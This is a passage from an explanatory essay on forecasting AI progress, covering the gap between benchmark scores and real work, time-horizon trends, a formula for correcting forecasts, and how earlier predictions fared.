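In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of general capability, a scale that merges many benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, so even the top scorers still couldn't be trusted to do these tasks alone.

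### Why 65% is still a failed task

Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the October outputs if an employee had submitted them. A score of 65% also doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the items AI met may have been the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

An AI can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely meet all of them. Suppose a task has 20 required items, and the AI meets each one with the same probability, independently of the others. At 65% per item, it meets all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so these numbers are only an illustration, but most of the growth in completed tasks comes when the per-item probability is already high.

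The value to an employer can jump at that point as well. As long as the output usually contains a serious fault, someone has to read all of it to find and fix the fault. Once the output is reliably good enough, most of that work disappears. For example, Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable routine chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. Dropping such tasks also holds down the average score, so a forecaster who looks only at the average will miss some of the progress.

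An imperfect result can be worth a lot before then if the missing part is small and easy to identify. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick judges that it probably couldn't run the business alone, but that he could make a real attempt with a few hours of human work a week. His other trials found weaknesses in taste. Fable made a course website on European literature that was accurate but joyless. It didn't notice the problem by itself, but fixed it within minutes once he complained.

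Sudden jumps on single tasks need not cause a jump across the whole economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI's improvement was mostly broad and continuous, with little sign of sudden mastery of narrow groups of tasks. This is consistent with individual tasks having thresholds, if AI crosses them at different times. The finding makes a sudden collapse of office employment less likely, though broad improvement can still be fast.

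### Mathematics, where scores carried over

The gap has been much smaller in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which meant translating the known proof into a form that a computer can check. The model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Rising FrontierMath scores were therefore a reliable sign that AI would soon contribute to research mathematics.

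In mathematics, benchmark questions are close to real work. The statement of an open problem, like that of a test question, contains nearly everything that matters, and a valid proof doesn't also have to suit a client's house style.

Automatic checking also makes unreliable models useful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a computer can recognise a correct proof. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give about a 95% chance of at least one correct proof, and nobody has to read the failures, whereas an editor would have to read all 300 drafts of a research report. Developers can use the same check in training, so models get more practice at work where their mistakes do the least harm.

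Progress differs even between two technical fields, which counts against discounting every benchmark score by the same amount. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on mathematics at its release but trailed Fable 5.1 in software. AI research contains both kinds of work. A speedup to a training program is easy to check, much like a proof, but choosing an experiment and interpreting the result are closer to the task on which Astra mistook its own error for a discovery.

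### Missing ability or slow adoption?

Economic effects may be weak mainly because companies are slow to use what AI can already do, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In that case, the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness would be smaller than it appears from the economic data.

People have been quick to try AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that nearly 53% of the population took up generative AI within three years of its mass-market release, faster than personal computers or the internet. Revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025. By early 2026, US consumers were getting an estimated $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid. That value doesn't appear in company profits, and little of it appears in GDP, so AI could be quite useful even if both barely change.

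The employment effect is visible but small. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, which is less than 0.1% of US workers. The count misses AI-related cuts that companies explained in other ways, and it may include cuts they would have made without AI.

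Profits, productivity and employment are poor tests of whether slow adoption or missing ability explains the gap, because either would keep the effects modest at this stage. A better test is to give the models work at an employer eager to use AI, where they should succeed if adoption is the obstacle and fail if they lack the ability. Epoch was such an employer, supplied the context and had no regulator in the way, and the models still fell short. This is good evidence that they lack the ability to do those tasks, though Epoch is a single small employer and a normal company would have allowed a second attempt.

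They also disagree about what follows once a model is good enough. Epoch started using AI for charts soon after the models met the standard, which suggests that ability had been the obstacle there. But an AI research institute adopts AI unusually quickly, and a bank or hospital would probably take longer. The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months supports the slow-adoption account, since few clients could have reorganised their purchasing in that time. People are almost certainly still doing some work that AI can now do acceptably.

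A cleaner test would follow companies that keep the same model for a year or two. If their gains kept growing as they learned to use it, slow adoption would explain much of the shortfall. If the gains came mainly when they later switched to a better model, the models' ability would explain more. METR's pilot points towards ability, because a newer model gave a 1.8-fold speedup on the same research task, but it lasted only eight hours and provides little evidence about how organisations learn.

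Neither account considers price. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks already can't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate of the cost per acceptable result. Its July tests allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and 15.8% of the results were acceptable, so each acceptable result cost up to about $950. Clients had paid freelancers $600 on average. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, the cost falls to at most about $360, excluding the cost of paying someone to identify the acceptable results. A client who waited until November to use AI for such work may have done so because of the price, not because they were slow to adopt it or lacked a capable model.

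## Correcting a forecast for the gap

To correct a forecast for the usefulness gap, a forecaster has to choose an event to forecast and a trend that leads to it, then estimate how much the measurements overstate real ability. The event has to be chosen first because a correction that suits one event can be badly wrong for another.

### Choosing the event

People use "timelines" for several different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts some of them separately. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than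 top human experts at virtually all tasks. Even then, AI might not have replaced most office workers, because companies would still have to adopt it.

For the automation of AI research, a forecaster can mostly ignore slow adoption elsewhere, but still has to allow for the gap in ability.

AI research also matters because automating it could change every later date in a forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says that AI progress depends on computing power, data and skilled people. He says progress might become much faster if AI could replace the people, but a shortage of computing power and data might still hold it back, even if the supply of talent grew by several orders of magnitude.

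People disagree about whether AI would soon automate other work too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher to soon use it to build AI that can do all digital work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this. They expect delays from outside AI research, such as the need to collect data in other fields, and faster progress inside an AI company is no evidence against such delays. A forecast of mass job automation therefore needs to add further time to the date for automating AI research.

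### Reading the trend

Forecasters usually extend the trend in AI time horizons. One of the metric's creators described its limits in a January 2026 note for METR. A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human 16 hours, and an AI that succeeds usually needs much less time. People also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't estimate horizons at 99% reliability, because it would need around 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

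The estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. With a doubling time of six months, moving from one end to the other changes a forecast by 1.7 years. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a similarly wide interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

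METR knows the growth rate better than the horizon of any one model, because the trend covers task lengths that differ by a factor of roughly 10,000. A forecaster still has to choose between a doubling time of about seven months, which fits the models since 2019, and about four months, which fits those since 2024. In September 2025, Rein thought, with low confidence, that the faster trend had become the better guide.

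Very long horizons are hard to interpret. METR's tasks were all self-contained, with no repeated human interaction, while most projects that take months involve other people. Its measurements therefore couldn't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager would usually give a person.

### Working out the delay

With an event and a trend chosen, the date depends on four numbers:

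years to target = *D* × log₂(*kT* / *H*)

*H* is the measured horizon, *T* is the horizon the event requires, and *D* is the doubling time in years. The messiness tax, *k*, divides the measured horizon and is the reciprocal of Barak's multiplier (*k* = 1/*c*). The logarithm is the number of doublings from today's real horizon, *H*/*k*, to *T*.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose *H* is 16 hours, *T* is 160 hours (about a month of full-time work), and *D* is half a year. With no tax (*k* = 1), the target is 3.3 doublings away, and reaching it takes 1.7 years. With *k* = 10, it takes 3.3 years. If the doubling time on real work is also a full year, it takes 6.6 years. The table adds a target ten times as long.

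| Correction | Years to 160 hours | Years to 1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 1, *D* = 0.5) | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Constant tax (*k* = 10, *D* = 0.5) | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Slower growth (*k* = 1, *D* = 1) | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Both (*k* = 10, *D* = 1) | 6.6 | 10.0 |

A constant tax adds *D* × log₂*k* years, which is 1.7 years for either target in the example. Slower growth stretches the whole forecast, adding 1.7 years to the nearer target and 3.3 to the farther one. Less than two years of progress at the faster rate makes up for a tax of ten, so a tax that large is not enough to discredit the trend.

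*T* may be the hardest number to choose. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Barak's essay for Windows on Theory suggests that *T* may not have to be enormous, because people divide long projects into pieces that take a day, a week or a quarter, and an AI that can do the pieces might be able to do any combination of them.

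### Constant tax or slower growth?

Barak bases his case for a constant tax partly on METR's results in other domains, where the data are sparse but roughly fit the same kind of trend. He also thinks the rapid rise in the use of models shows that their abilities aren't limited to test conditions.

METR's comparison of messier and cleaner tasks supports him. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but in METR's original 2025 study they improved at a similar rate on both kinds. But the comparison covers a narrow range of messiness. One of Rein's colleagues wouldn't call any of the tasks messy, because each has an automatic scoring rule and instructions saying what to do. In real work, much of the difficulty is deciding what to do.

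Visual computer use, in which a model operates software by looking at the screen, is the clearest case where time horizons are much shorter but grow at a similar rate. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in its main results, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Ho reported for Epoch AI that these horizons grew about as fast as the main ones, doubling roughly twice a year. At that rate, visual computer use is about 2.7 to 3.3 years behind software tasks.

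These comparisons are all between test tasks. The growth rate could still be lower in work such as choosing a research direction, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. A success rate of zero can't show how fast an ability is growing, because it could result from a large constant tax, slower growth or a missing ability.

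The evidence therefore favours a constant *k* in software and computer use, but there is very little evidence about work that depends on judgment. A forecaster can test whether *k* is constant by measuring it twice. Suppose *k* rises from 5 to 10 in a year when the tested horizon quadruples. The real horizon has then only doubled, so *D* for real work is one year instead of half a year. With only one measurement of *k*, the forecaster in the example has little basis for choosing between 3.3 and 6.6 years.

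### Adding time for each gap

A single tax doesn't identify which abilities are missing. The "benchmarks and gaps" model behind Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) is an attempt to list them. It starts with a forecast of when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine learning problems that take engineers about eight hours each. It then adds time for each difference between those problems and a programmer's job at an AI company, such as longer projects, larger codebases and work without ready-made feedback.

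People can then argue about each gap separately. But the time each gap takes to close is largely a guess, and so is the assumption that they close one after another. Six gaps that each take four months to close would take two years in sequence, but only four months if developers closed them all at the same time.

The blogger titotal criticised the group's timeline models in 2025 for resting on too little evidence. One objection was to simulations in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings take only five years. The starting point matters much less on such a curve. In the example above, the untaxed forecast falls to 1.5 years, and a tax of ten adds one year instead of 1.7. The assumed shape of the curve can therefore affect the forecast more than any measurement of the gap, and Rein thinks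 there are too few data points to determine the shape.

The group's later AI Futures Model has the same weakness. METR notes that one parameter, which controls how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's progress report describes a researcher's simplified version of this model. A simpler model makes it easier to see which assumptions produce the date, but it doesn't make those assumptions more certain.

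In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added revenue and coding uplift as alternatives to the time horizon, and preferred uplift. In the simplest version, uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speedup at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a twentyfold speedup for an Automated Coder. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

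This method doesn't need a messiness tax, because uplift already measures help with real work. It does need an accurate estimate of uplift, and METR's developer trial showed how badly people can misjudge that. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible speedup. Starting the same calculation there gives spring 2030. He relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and argued that even if their answers were exaggerated, the growth rate would be about right unless the exaggeration was growing too.

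Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. The biggest change came after METR reviewed Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

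They inferred from METR's review that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would have been without it. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Their methods now gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

That is a lot to base on METR's estimate, which was very uncertain and came mainly from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be capable of fully automating AI research.

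Another correction uses the pace of events since the scenario came out. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A slower pace works like a larger *D*, because it delays distant events more than near ones. The group behind the scenario also considered 2027 only the single most likely year, and their median forecasts were later.

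### Forecasting from real tasks

A forecaster can avoid much of this by asking when AI will do specific real-world tasks. Ho did this in February 2026 for the three tasks he had tried to hand over. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, then estimated when AI would produce something he would use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model | Worked, but with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
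| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | Needed rewriting from scratch | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article onto two publishing sites | Copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho still used a benchmark trend for the website, because it was a fairly well-defined software task. He expected AI to have a time horizon of roughly a day by the end of 2026 and thought the website would take a person several days. He saw no trend to extend for the article, so he relied on judgment. He found writing the article easier than building the website, but expected AI to take longer to learn to do it, partly because good writing is hard to measure and AI developers earn more from coding.

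The even-odds dates are all still in the future. No model met the employee standard in Hong's November tests at Epoch, which fits Ho's low odds for 2026, but those tests used other tasks and so are only indirect evidence about his forecasts. The website forecast looks the most likely to prove too cautious, since Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours within weeks of the forecast. The article forecast still looks reasonable. If Ho's odds were right and the tasks independent, there would be a 77% chance that AI would still be unable to do any of the three tasks at the end of the year, so three failures would be weak evidence about his accuracy.

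*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) improves on this design. It lists two tasks in each of five categories, one with about an 80% chance of success by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Forecasts like these can prove too optimistic or too cautious within a year.

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. He would move to other work, where automation would face some obstacles nobody had noticed. For instance, if AI wrote better podcast questions than his team, someone would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. Forecasters who reduce a job to one task therefore tend to predict its automation too early.

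### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters who expected progress to slow have done badly so far. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

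Todd expected faster progress than most people, but he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the same date, and models reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, which models reached in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

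Todd traces many of his errors to placing his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. In the formula, his *D* was too large. Others did better over a shorter period. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Respondents to the same survey underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points.

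This record is good evidence against assuming a longer doubling time just because recent progress looks too fast to last. It is much weaker evidence about the messiness tax, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all measure performance on test tasks. Someone could have predicted all three correctly and still been wrong about how useful the models would be.

Todd's questions about real use produced smaller surprises. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, and revenue also beat most forecasts. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and they were right. Someone who predicted very fast benchmark progress and little change in the wider economy would have done well, and could have based that prediction on either a large usefulness gap or slow adoption.
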